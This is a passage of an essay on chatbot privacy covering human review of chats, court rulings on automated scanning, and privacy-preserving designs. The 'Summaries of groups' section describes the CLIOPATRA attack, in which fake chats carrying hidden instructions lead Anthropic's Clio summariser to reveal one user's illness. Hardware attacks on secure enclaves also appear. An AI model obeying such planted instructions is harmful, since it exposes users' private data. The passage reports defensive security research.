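Contractors see conversations without usernames, but a thief who broke into the main system might get both the chats and the account details, and would have no duty of confidentiality. How much he could take depends on how much the company has kept. The order to preserve logs therefore increased the risk of a leak as well as the chance that lawyers would read the logs.

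People can also publish their own chats by mistake. ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link. A user may think of this as showing the chat to one friend, but the friend can forward the link, and the next person may see much more than the reply the user wanted to share.

A company could also sell the chats or use them for new purposes. OpenAI states that it does not sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. It does show advertisements in ChatGPT, with settings for how it personalises them. A company can use conversations to choose advertisements without sharing them with advertisers, as Google once did with Gmail messages, so Ana would also need to check the personalisation settings.

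Users may not expect their conversations to be used for training. A proposed class action from October 2026 accuses OpenAI of training its models on sensitive data from millions of children without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. Nobody has to read a conversation for a model to be trained on it. But if models can reproduce newspaper articles, as the New York Times alleges, a model might in principle include a line from one user's confession in its reply to a stranger. This is less likely than reproducing a well-known article, because the article may appear in the training data many times and the confession only once, and because OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in that data.

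### Eight secrets in one account

The earlier comparison between one page told to a counsellor and ten typed to a chatbot used only averages. Another illustrative example shows what an average can hide. Suppose Ana would tell a friend two secrets but tells a chatbot eight, and a person later reads each of the eight with probability *p*. On average, people learn 8*p* secrets through the chatbot. When *p* is greater than 0.25, that is more than the two her friend would have learned.

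But very different situations can produce an average of two secrets read. Suppose *p* is exactly 0.25. If the eight secrets are in separate places, and each is read or not independently of the others, the chance that people read all eight is 0.25 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 65,000. If they are all in one account, and anyone who opens it reads everything, there is a 75 per cent chance that people learn nothing and a 25 per cent chance that one person learns all eight.

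The single account is the more realistic picture of what a hacker or an opponent's lawyer would see, and the memory summary brings ordinary review somewhat closer to it. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that chatbots increasingly combine what a user tells them into one detailed profile, which researchers call an "algorithmic self-portrait". The profile makes the chatbot more helpful to Ana, but it would also help anyone else who wanted to know about her.

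Secrets can also do more damage together. A reader who learns only that a woman drinks, or only that she works nights at a pharmacy, knows very little, but one who learns both, along with the name of her town, may be able to identify her. With people, Ana can avoid this by keeping up the separate personae that Elliott and Soifer describe. Her sister knows about the drinking and an old colleague knows about the trouble at work, but she has told only the chatbot about both.

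If *p* is only 1 per cent, the expected number of secrets that people read is 0.08, a twenty-fifth of what the friend hears. By that measure, telling the chatbot is much safer than telling the friend. But a stranger still has a 1 in 100 chance of learning everything. If that chance applies each year and the company keeps the chats for 20 years, the total chance is about 18 per cent. Ana might reasonably prefer the certainty that a friend she chose knows two things about her.

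### Rare, pseudonymous and useful

A company could reply that human review is rare, that reviewers don't know whose chats they are reading, and that the reviews make everyone safer. Each of these points has some merit.

We can only guess how rare quality review is. Suppose 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day for 250 days a year, or 12.5 million conversations in total. If each came from a different one of ChatGPT's 900 million users, reviewers would read something by a little over 1 per cent of users each year. That is far below 25 per cent, the level above which Ana's eight secrets would expose her more, on average, than telling a friend two. So the company is probably right that the typical user has little to fear from this route. But on these assumptions reviewers would still read conversations from millions of people, and the low average doesn't help a user whose reviewer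 recognises her.

Pseudonymity helps Ana too, much as the towel round the head helps the woman in Elliott and Soifer's example. But it protects users mainly where the stakes are low, because the readers who can do the most to them usually know their names. Police who receive a referral need to know who the user is, and so does a lawyer who wants to use a chat against her in court.

Safety is a good reason to let trained staff read a chat in which someone seems to be planning a murder, but a weaker reason for Project Lily's quality review, which operates separately from the teams that look for such threats. The review has some safety value because it aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and lawsuits have blamed an overly flattering version of the chatbot for contributing to several suicides. But a company could study flattery by asking for volunteers, or by paying people to have conversations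 for reviewers to read. Those conversations would include fewer intimate confessions and might give a less accurate picture of how the chatbot treats people in distress. A company can't rely on volunteers to find planned murders, because people planning them are unlikely to volunteer.

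## How courts have treated reading by machine

Before a contractor reads one of Ana's chats, software goes through many people's chats and picks out a few. Courts have found this kind of automated selection, whether of messages, faces or movements, harder to classify than reading by a person. American courts ask whether it is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. If it is, the police usually need a warrant, and if it isn't, the amendment does not restrict them. European courts ask whether it is an "interference" with the right to private life or to control over one's data, which is lawful only if the state can justify it.

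### Dogs that smell only drugs

The American cases begin with an animal. In United States v. Place (1983), the Supreme Court considered a dog that had sniffed a traveller's luggage at a New York airport. The justices said that this was not a search, because the dog could reveal only whether the bag contained illegal drugs, and everything else in it stayed hidden. (Place won anyway, because the agents had kept his luggage too long.)

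In Illinois v. Caballes (2005), a trooper stopped a driver for speeding while another walked a dog round the car, and the dog led them to marijuana in the boot. The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband affects no legitimate privacy interest. It contrasted the dog with a heat-sensing camera pointed at a house, which can also detect innocent activities such as taking a bath.

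The Court's reasoning about drug-sniffing dogs differs from Posner's argument that a computer can't invade privacy because it isn't sentient. A dog is sentient, but the Court considered what the police could learn from the dog, not what the dog understood. By the same reasoning, a machine could understand every letter in a suitcase without searching it, as long as it could report only "drugs" or "no drugs".

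Justice Souter objected in dissent that real dogs make mistakes, which lead officers to search the car boots of innocent people. Filters make mistakes too. *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) reports that Carnivore, an FBI system for wiretapping e-mail, once picked up messages from people it was not supposed to cover, and an agent then threw out the intercepts, including some about Osama bin Laden.

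The software most like a drug dog compares files with the digital fingerprints of known images of child abuse. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an investigator who then opens a matching file is conducting a search. In United States v. Wilson (2021), an investigator without a warrant opened four e-mail attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a search because he learned more from the pictures than the software had reported. In United States v. Miller (2020), the Sixth Circuit considered such matches so reliable that looking at the files added almost nothing.

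None of this would let the police scan for messages like Ana's, since drinking is legal. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) defends a broader filter, which would report details from a private database only when its confidence reached probable cause or higher, and would withhold anything unlikely to matter to the investigation. Such a filter would expose fewer innocent people than an officer reading through the files. But Calo's hypothetical software, which scans a psychologist's notes for marijuana use and mails out tickets, might also meet this standard. Most patients would think it had intruded on their therapy even if it never made a mistake.

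### The Warshak remark

Steven Warshak objected when the government obtained his e-mails from his provider without a warrant. The government argued, among other things, that users cannot expect privacy because providers already screen e-mail for viruses and illegal images. In 2007 a panel of the Sixth Circuit disagreed, writing that a computer's scanning of millions of e-mails "does not invade an individual's content-based privacy interest" (quoted in *Computer Processing and the Law*).

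The panel was protecting Warshak when it made this remark, which some people quote in defence of scanning. Like Tokson, it reasoned that a user who exposes her mail only to a machine has not given up her privacy in it.

The remark is also no longer law. The full court vacated the decision in 2008 because Warshak had sued too early. In 2010, when he appealed his criminal conviction, the same court held that the government needs a warrant to get the contents of e-mails from a provider. It also held that a provider's mere ability to read e-mail does not end the user's expectation of privacy, so it did not need to distinguish machines from people.

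In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, since they give them to the phone company. The company's switching equipment had replaced human operators, but the justices were "not inclined" to reach a different result because the company "has decided to automate". Callers therefore lost the same protection whether they gave a number to a machine or to a person.

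*Computer Processing and the Law* considers the reverse case, in which a warrant doesn't let the police inspect the contents of messages, but they may use software to filter them. If machines and people are equivalent, it is hard to see why the police couldn't have people do the filtering instead, but few judges would want to allow it.

### Nineteen phones and 500 million accounts

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to the question again in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, the police got a warrant requiring Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres around that time. Google supplied records without names for 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine and then three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. The majority held that the police had conducted a search when they acquired his data from Google.

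But Google had to check a database of more than 500 million users to find those 19. As Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains, Chatrie argued that Google had therefore searched all of them on the government's behalf. He compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain something illegal. If he is right, the police searched hundreds of millions of people whose records no officer saw. The Court left the warrant's validity to the lower court without indicating what it thought of this argument.

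In an abstract on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the legal scholar Orin Kerr proposes measuring a database search mainly by the filter's settings, and asking "what information is exposed to human observation", whether expressly or by implication. On this view, the size of the database does not determine the size of the search.

The words "by implication" matter because the police also learn something about the people a search does not return. If they ask for everyone in a small town who has confessed to drink-driving, and Ana's name is not on the list, they have learned a little about her. They learn much less about each Google user by finding out that he or she was not near one credit union in Virginia.

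*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues for more protection, saying courts should treat police use of video-labelling software as a Fourth Amendment search. Some American police forces run this software on their camera networks (Chicago has over 32,000 linked cameras). It labels nearly everything in view, so an officer can later ask for every red hat or white van. The article accepts that computers only match patterns of pixels and do not "see" as people do, but it describes the matching as an active search process, unlike an officer watching a screen. On this view, the software's lack of understanding is no excuse, because the labels make it possible to follow a person across a city.

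### Human observability and Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies inevitably also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. An analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose and a recorded reason based on facts before she queries the collected data.

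In 2023 the NSA exempted "processing" from these rules. The government's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* describes processing as work such as labelling or indexing data before an analyst queries it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the change, and the following year it approved a CIA system that mines data as soon as it arrives but shows an analyst nothing until she makes a query.

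The exemption did not apply if a program went beyond processing information, either by presenting it for a person to inspect or by making "affirmative use" of it by itself. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, reports the court's example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement. In Ana's cases, the exemption would cover the software that organises her stored message in Case C, but not the software that shows the message to a reviewer in Case D or raises the price of her insurance in Case E.

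The court considered automated processing less intrusive than human review but, according to the note, did not explain why. The note proposes "human observability" as the explanation. On this view, information inside an automated system is inert, and legal scrutiny should begin when an action makes it observable outside the system. The no-fly list counts as making information observable, because people can observe that someone is on it. The note adds that current AI systems probably cannot run queries themselves, since they would have to justify each query before looking at the data.

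This is a sensible place for a rule about databases, but observability seems the wrong reason for it. Ana can observe that her insurance costs more, but nobody can observe her message or the reason for the price. If software moved her job application to the bottom of a pile that no one finished reading, nobody would observe anything, yet she would have a serious complaint. One could defend the note by saying that somebody might in principle have noticed, but then almost any use of the information would count as observable. The surveillance court's rule is clearer. It applies when a person inspects the information or when anything, human or not, uses it.

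The proposal also gives little weight to Case C. An analyst with a good enough reason can query the stored messages at any time, but the proposal treats the messages as inert until someone does.

### Software that listens to customer calls

Wiretap laws apply to private companies, unlike the Fourth Amendment. California's law prohibits outsiders from reading, or trying to learn, the contents or meaning of a communication in transit unless everyone involved consents. In Ambriz v. Google, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's AI had listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents.

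Google argued that it had only supplied the companies with a tool. In California a person may be able to use a tape recorder where they could not invite a stranger to listen on another line, so much depended on which of these the software resembled. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case continue, holding that it was enough that Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, even if it never did. That August another judge allowed a similar suit against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant had taken a woman's order for Domino's pizza.

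These rulings came early in the cases, when judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and other California judges have asked what the software company did with the data rather than what it could do. Still, the capability test closely resembles a control account. Under this test, Case C is a potential violation before anybody opens the file, even if the software understands nothing in it. The test also offers a practical way to decide whether a chatbot is a tool or a recipient. It is more like a recipient if its maker can use what people tell it, and more like a tool if it can only serve the person using it.

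### Number plates in Bavaria

Police in Bavaria used hidden devices to read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with a list. The system immediately deleted any plate that was not on the list. When the software reported a match, an officer checked the picture and deleted the record if the software had misread the plate. A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria asked the courts to stop the police from scanning his car.

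Three German courts disagreed about when automatic number plate scanning interferes with a driver's rights. The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court thought that scanning and deleting a plate did not interfere with them, but that the likelihood of a false match did, because an officer would see it. Posner could have agreed with that. The Federal Administrative Court found no interference even when an officer looked at a false match, because he did so only to correct the machine's mistake. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) then held that the police interfere with the rights of every driver whose plate they scan, whether or not there is a match. The court abandoned its 2008 view to reach this result, and the judges voted five to two on the point.

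The court still accepts that there is no interference if a system picks up data only for technical reasons and deletes it without a trace, and the authorities take no interest in it. But the Bavarian police wanted to check every car, since they could not find the wanted ones otherwise. The court said that using software to do the checking "does not change anything", except that the police could check far more people. Drivers could continue unhindered only because the check found nothing against them, and the judges thought people in a free society should not have to prove their innocence in this way.

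The German judges treated speed cameras as a different case, because these measure every car but record who is driving only after detecting an offence. Such a camera, like the drug dog, gives the police no information about identifiable people who obey the law. German and American judges might therefore agree about a detector that identifies nobody until it finds something illegal.

Still, the Federal Constitutional Court said that deleting a plate within seconds, before any person learned of it, made the interference significantly less serious. The secrecy of the scans and the number of innocent drivers made it more serious. Overall, the judges considered the interference serious enough to require specific grounds and an important purpose, but they upheld much of the Bavarian law.

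The argument about proving one's innocence is closer to the republican concern with power than to a concern with control, because a driver who gladly agreed to the scan would still be undergoing a police check. This is so even though the right at stake, "informational self-determination", sounds like control.

### Strasbourg and Cardiff

In Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the bulk interception by GCHQ that Omand had defended. The court divided the process into four stages: the agency intercepts and initially keeps communications, applies search terms to them automatically, has analysts examine what the search selects, and finally keeps and uses the results, sometimes sharing them with others. It held that the right to private life applies at every stage and that the interference grows as the process continues. In the court's view,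 intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not a particularly significant interference, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst studies what a particular person wrote.

Omand had argued that observation requires a human observer. The court in effect rejected the idea that privacy is intruded on only when a person looks, but accepted that a human observer makes the intrusion worse. It found that Britain had violated the right to privacy because no independent body authorised the interception, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and staff could use terms linked to particular people without prior internal approval.

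In Britain, Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition on a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. The cameras could scan up to 50 faces a second and compare them with a watchlist. If a face did not match, the system deleted its measurements almost immediately, without any officer seeing them. In 2019 the High Court held that scanning these faces still interfered with privacy, and that it did not matter that no human ever had access to the data.

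Bridges lost in that court because the judges thought the interference lawful. He won on appeal in 2020 because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. However, the Court of Appeal considered the effect on Bridges himself negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. The German judges, by contrast, treated the number of innocent people scanned as a reason to take the scans more seriously. This disagreement matters for machines because one machine can affect half a million people very slightly, and it is not obvious whether those small effects add up to a large one.

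### The rulings and Ana's cases

The drivers and pedestrians in these rulings did not choose to be scanned, whereas Ana sent her message to the program, so the comparison uses a version of Case B in which a program scans her message without her permission and then deletes it. The last column gives the account that each court's reasoning most resembles, though no court adopted one by name.

| Ruling | Ana's case | Decision | Nearest account |
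|---|---|---|---|
| Caballes (2005) | B, if the program could report only crimes | No search | Access, but only to lawful secrets |
| Warshak panel (2007, vacated) | B | No invasion of privacy in the content | Human-only access |
| Chatrie (2026) | D | A search once police acquire the data; the scan itself left open | Access |
| Surveillance court (2023) | C, D and E | Query rules apply in D and E, not to processing in C | Access, plus a rule about use |
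| Ambriz (2025) | C | Suit may continue | Control |
| German number plates (2018) | B | Interference, though deletion reduces its weight | Control and non-domination |
| Big Brother Watch (2021) | B, C and D | Interference in all three, greatest in D | Control, with human access adding weight |
| Bridges (2019 and 2020) | B | Interference, but negligible for one person | Control |

### What the judges disagree about

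American and European courts disagree less about machines than the table suggests. An American judge who calls a scan a search will usually have to require a warrant, which is hardly practical for a system that checks everybody. This gives her a reason to hold that the search begins only when a person sees the result. A German judge can call the same scan an interference and still allow it if the purpose is important enough. Both might let the police use a well-regulated scanner, and both would worry more once an officer looked at the results.

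A disagreement remains about people whom the machine checks and clears. Orin Kerr treats privacy as a matter of information, and the police learn almost nothing about a driver whose plate the system deletes. The German court focuses on the police's intention to check the driver, and treats the check as something done to him even if nobody remembers it. A shopper might well mind being followed by store detectives until they were satisfied, even if they learned only that he bought some milk.

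Neither legal threshold settles whether a scan is morally an intrusion. Judges choose thresholds partly because police and lower courts can apply them. In Chatrie, according to Just Security, the justices refused to exempt short periods of location data partly because they saw no workable way to set a cutoff. That is a good reason for a rule, but it does not show that seeing an hour of someone's movements intrudes on his privacy as much as seeing a month of them.

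The American test also depends on which expectations of privacy society accepts as reasonable. If people became used to software scanning their messages, courts might protect those messages less, even though the scanning itself had not changed.

Legal protection against reading by machine can depend on who owns the machine. *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* (2024) explains that the Fourth Amendment, as courts now read it, restricts only the state and its agents. If the police scanned Ana's message for signs of drinking, a court might call it a search. If her insurer ran the same program on the same message for its own purposes, it would not be a Fourth Amendment search, although she would probably mind it just as much.

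## Systems built so that no person can read

Where the law doesn't restrict a company, Ana has to rely on what it tells her, and that can be wrong. An article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the expenses app Expensify, which advertised that its software scanned users' receipts automatically. When the software couldn't read a receipt, people read it. For a time, they included casual workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who could see hotel bills, addresses and signatures.

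Several companies have since tried to build systems in which staff cannot read the data. Such a system would put Ana in Case B, where a program processes her message and deletes it, and nobody could have read it.

| Design | What it should prevent | What Ana must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on her own phone | The company receiving her message | The phone's software, and anyone who can unlock the phone |
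| Isolated hardware in a data centre | Staff reading the message while a model works on it | The chipmakers, the people who check the software, and whoever guards the building |
| Group summaries | Staff learning about individuals | The models that write the summaries, and the rules on who may bypass them |
| Redaction filters | Reviewers learning who wrote a message | The filter's accuracy |

Only the first two designs are meant to achieve Case B. With group summaries and redaction filters, the company limits what its staff see but still has a readable copy, as in Case C.

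### On Ana's own phone

If a model running on Ana's phone answers her, her message doesn't have to leave the phone. If it stays there, no company has a copy to lose, sell or hand over to a court. She still has to trust the phone's software not to send the message or back it up elsewhere.

The people she lives with are then the most likely to read the conversation. If the phone keeps it, her husband can read it once he knows her passcode. Processing on the phone protects her privacy from companies and states (vertical privacy) but not from the people around her (horizontal privacy).

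The main drawback of running AI on a phone is that the phone can handle only fairly small models. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) gives this as a reason for sending some work to a data centre.

### Isolated hardware

On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough access can read whatever a model is working on. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest, including from the operating system and the people who run it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside. If Ana used WhatsApp's Private Processing, the main steps would be these:

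1. Her phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose app it is.
2. The phone connects through another company's relay, so that Meta doesn't see her internet address.
3. The isolated machine sends an attestation. The phone checks the software's digital fingerprint against a log that Cloudflare, an outside company, hosts.
4. The phone encrypts her message with a key that only the phone and the isolated machine hold.
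5. The model writes a reply, and the machine encrypts it, sends it back and keeps nothing once the session is over.

The attestation makes this more than a promise, because if Meta wanted to run software that copied messages, it would have to list that software in the log, where researchers might notice it. The relay also helps, because an employee curious about Ana could not tell which machine was handling her message.

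Meta first used the system for tasks such as summarising unread messages. It now also offers Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with its chatbot. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, "no one — not even Meta" can read the conversation. Of the products described here, Incognito Chat comes closest to Case B for someone who wants to confide in a chatbot.

Apple's earlier, similar system, *Private Cloud Compute*, rules out special access that would let maintenance staff bypass its protections. The system must also keep no data after answering, enforce its guarantees by technical means, prevent attackers from singling out one user, and let outsiders verify all this. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension to Google's data centres, with chips from Nvidia and Intel, though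 Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and publishes that software for inspection. For the most sensitive components, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so a forger should need to defeat more than one.

Google's Private AI Compute relied more on Google itself when the security firm NCC Group reviewed it in 2025. The user's phone relied on a central Google system called Borg Prime to check the attestations. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the design protects users well against a rogue administrator. But Google could still expose their data if it decided to "as a whole organization". For example, it could have Borg Prime approve altered software that sent a copy of the data elsewhere.

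Anderson and colleagues think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because a model has to work on readable text and whoever designs the chips could build in a leak. Cryptographers know how to compute on text that stays encrypted, but so far only for simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

### What auditors and attackers found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems, eight of them high-severity, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several. The system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have added code that recorded every message while the attestation still looked valid. Attestations also carried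 no proof that they were recent, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to impersonate Meta's servers.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The audit therefore worked, but it also shows how a system can appear to pass every check the phone makes and still leak data.

The log matters only if it works and somebody reads it. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May 2026 and found that 30 had never advanced past their starting point and 10 had not been set up. This suggests that outsiders could not check Meta's claim as well as Meta had said they could, though it doesn't show that Meta could read any chats.

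The hardware also has weaknesses. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a computer's memory and its motherboard. They used mostly second-hand parts and spent under $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way, so an attacker can spot repeated values and work out secret keys. With a key stolen from an Intel machine, they could forge attestations for computers that had no protection. They also extracted keys from an isolated AMD machine, and Private Processing uses AMD processors.

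The attacker needs physical access and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the operating system. Intel and AMD don't count such attacks among those their products should stop, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that users must be able to trust whoever runs the data centre. That is reasonable advice for a bank renting computers from Amazon, but it is less comforting for Ana because the company with physical access to the WhatsApp machines may be the one she is trying to keep out.

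These systems don't quite reach Case B. They make it very hard for a curious employee to read Ana's message, but a determined company might still manage it, at some expense and some risk of discovery. Someone who thinks of privacy in terms of risk could call that close enough. A republican could not, because the company still has some power over Ana, even if that power would now be hard to use in secret.

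### Summaries of groups

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to learn how people use its chatbot Claude without having staff read their conversations. A small model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A larger model then describes each remaining group, and a final automated check removes descriptions that contain private information. Ana's message might be one of hundreds covered by the description "asked for advice about cutting down on alcohol".

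In a test, about 10 per cent of 5,000 conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. These were scored by a model that had been right on 98 per cent of a separate set of test examples. However, people had to read 200 real conversations to check that the summaries were accurate.

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. But Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic also runs Clio to find misuse. In those runs, the company drops the minimum group size and the final check, and can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff may then read the conversations, as in Case D. Clio can't replace other safety checks, because it looks for patterns and would probably miss a single person planning a murder.

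In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Suppose an attacker knows Ana's age, her sex and one of her symptoms. He writes many fake chats that mention the same details, so that Clio groups them with hers, and hides instructions in them telling the model to reveal the illness in the chat that differs from the rest. On invented medical chats, the attack extracted the illness in up to 65 per cent of cases, and when it produced an answer, that answer was almost never wrong.

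In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It gave the resulting descriptions of groups of conversations to a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes planting fake chats as possible but wildly impractical. An attacker would not know when Anthropic would sample conversations, and the fake chats would have to be randomly selected and pass human review.

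Anthropic seems right about the present risk to Ana. The 65 per cent figure applies only if her chat and the fakes are all in the set that Clio analyses, and each of these studies sampled only about 250,000 conversations from a far larger number. But the Imperial team started from finished results, so their failure is weak evidence that an attacker who plants chats beforehand would also fail. Annamalai and colleagues point out that if more researchers get access, more people will also know about a study in advance.

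Keeping people from reading the conversations also makes research harder. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading groups, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

### Filters that remove names

Some work requires a person to read whole conversations, as the contractors on Project Lily do, but a filter can at least hide who wrote them. In its model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) reports how much identifying text the released version detects.

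| Test text | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark, in several languages | 98% |
| Legal and medical questions | 80% |
| The same, after training on a tenth of that dataset | 96% |
| Short examples with a clue first, such as "my phone number is" | 86% |
| The same kinds of detail with no clue | 58% |

Small differences in these rates matter when a conversation contains several details. Suppose Ana's chat has five, and the filter catches or misses each one independently. A filter that catches 98 per cent of details would remove all five about 90 per cent of the time, while one that catches 80 per cent would do so about a third of the time. OpenAI trains versions of the filter for its own use, which may do better than the released one.

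A perfect score would not make Ana anonymous either. The filter looks for eight kinds of detail, such as names, addresses and account numbers, and is designed to keep context that is not strongly linked to a person. So if it let through the sentence about the night pharmacist, it would be working as intended.

Ana could also use such a filter herself. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so it can mask details before the text leaves the machine, as OpenAI points out in its announcement. She would then rely less on what the company does after it receives her message.

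### Scanning on the device

Processing on the phone doesn't always keep people out. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would be able to open the results only after about 30 matches on one account. An employee would then look at the matching pictures and report any that did show child abuse to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. It postponed the plan after heavy criticism and dropped it in December 2022.

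In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to detect abuse material, even in encrypted messages. With end-to-end encryption, the service can't read messages in transit, so the scanning would probably have to happen on users' devices. EU governments removed compulsory scanning from their version of the proposal in November 2025.

The case for scanning on the device is better than its critics sometimes admit. Almost every user would have no matches, so nobody would see any of their pictures. A company that scans on its own servers has to be able to open everyone's files. The children in the matching pictures also lose privacy each time someone passes the pictures on to other people.

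Critics reply that the software serves someone other than the phone's owner, that the owner can't inspect the list of fingerprints, and that a government could demand that the company add political images to it. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted the matching software from iPhones and made harmless images with the same fingerprints as other pictures. The European proposal also covered new images and attempts to groom children. Software can't find these by matching a list, so it would have to infer what people meant, and it would make more mistakes. In 2023 Apple made one of the critics' arguments itself, warning that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

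Both sides can agree that no person looks at most people's pictures. But a scanner is built to bring some pictures to a person's attention, and somebody other than the owner decides which. Private Processing, by contrast, should release nothing except the reply to the user. If Ana's phone scanned her messages for signs of drink-driving, a single false alarm would put her in Case D, even if false alarms were rare.

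### If nobody could ever read it

Suppose engineers solved all these problems, so that it was certain that no person could ever read Ana's message, and the program would only answer her and then delete it. Would she still have anything to object to?

The best argument that she would not lose privacy is that software can process her words without taking any away. Her keyboard app processes every letter, and the program that encrypts her message processes all of it. If processing alone took away privacy, encrypting a message would reduce her privacy, which is absurd. People fear that a reader will form an opinion, or remember, repeat or act on what he reads, and here none of that can happen. Anyone who still feels uneasy may not have fully accepted that this is certain. Nobody has ever had such a guarantee, so our intuitions about it may be poor.

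In the best argument on the other side, Ana wrote the words in a diary, and someone installed a program to scan it every night without asking her. In a 2006 article on the harm principle, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves no trace. You lose nothing, but he had no right to use your bed. Ana could say the same about her diary. Her complaint would be against the person who installed the program, so it would not depend on whether the program understood anything.

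This seems right, but it is a better argument that Ana was wronged than that she lost privacy. She would have much the same complaint if the intruder had used the diary as a pillow. The complaint also disappears if she chose to type her message to the chatbot and knew what would happen to it. She could then object on privacy grounds only if the chatbot itself counts as an observer, though she would still have chosen to tell it.

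Ana might also object that nobody at the company can check what the chatbot tells her. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise a chatbot when even its maker can't see what users asked. According to Quartz (2026), the head of WhatsApp told reporters that Incognito Chat declines or redirects some questions, so software has to decide alone which ones are dangerous. If it told her to stop drinking overnight, which can kill a heavy drinker, nobody at the company would see the mistake unless she reported it. She could reasonably want a way to show that one conversation to a person, as long as the choice was hers.

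## What AI assistants should do with personal information

Most chatbots do not prevent their makers' staff from reading conversations, so Ana's privacy depends a good deal on what her chatbot asks, remembers and passes on. If an AI system is not a moral agent, it has no duties, and the duties below belong to the companies that build and run assistants. In that case, "an assistant should" means that a company should make its assistant behave that way.

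### Six duties

An assistant should be truthful about who may read a conversation. Honesty requires this on any account of privacy, but some accounts give further reasons. If Ana loses privacy only when a person reads her words, the reviewer is the only threat to it, so she needs to know about him. If privacy is control over her information, she can't exercise it without knowing where her words might end up. A republican theorist would add that she can't complain about a reader she has never heard of.

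An assistant can also mislead users by staying silent about who might read their messages. Suppose Ana writes that she can finally tell someone because nobody will ever see it. If the company's staff could read the conversation, the assistant should correct her before she goes on. If it offers sympathy and ignores the remark, she will probably take that as agreement. But if the model runs only on her phone, a warning about staff would be false and might frighten her for nothing. Often the assistant won't know which settings apply, and it should say so.

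The second duty is to ask only for what the task requires. A chatbot has to ask Ana roughly how much she drinks to advise her safely, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous, but it doesn't need her employer's name.

Warmth makes this duty harder to keep. Cao and colleagues found that a chatbot's understanding and helpfulness were enough to get people to reveal sensitive details, even when they thought it could not care about them. So a company can't solve the problem just by making its chatbot seem less human, and a chatbot that understood nothing would be useless to Ana. It is better to judge the chatbot by whether what she reveals to it helps her.

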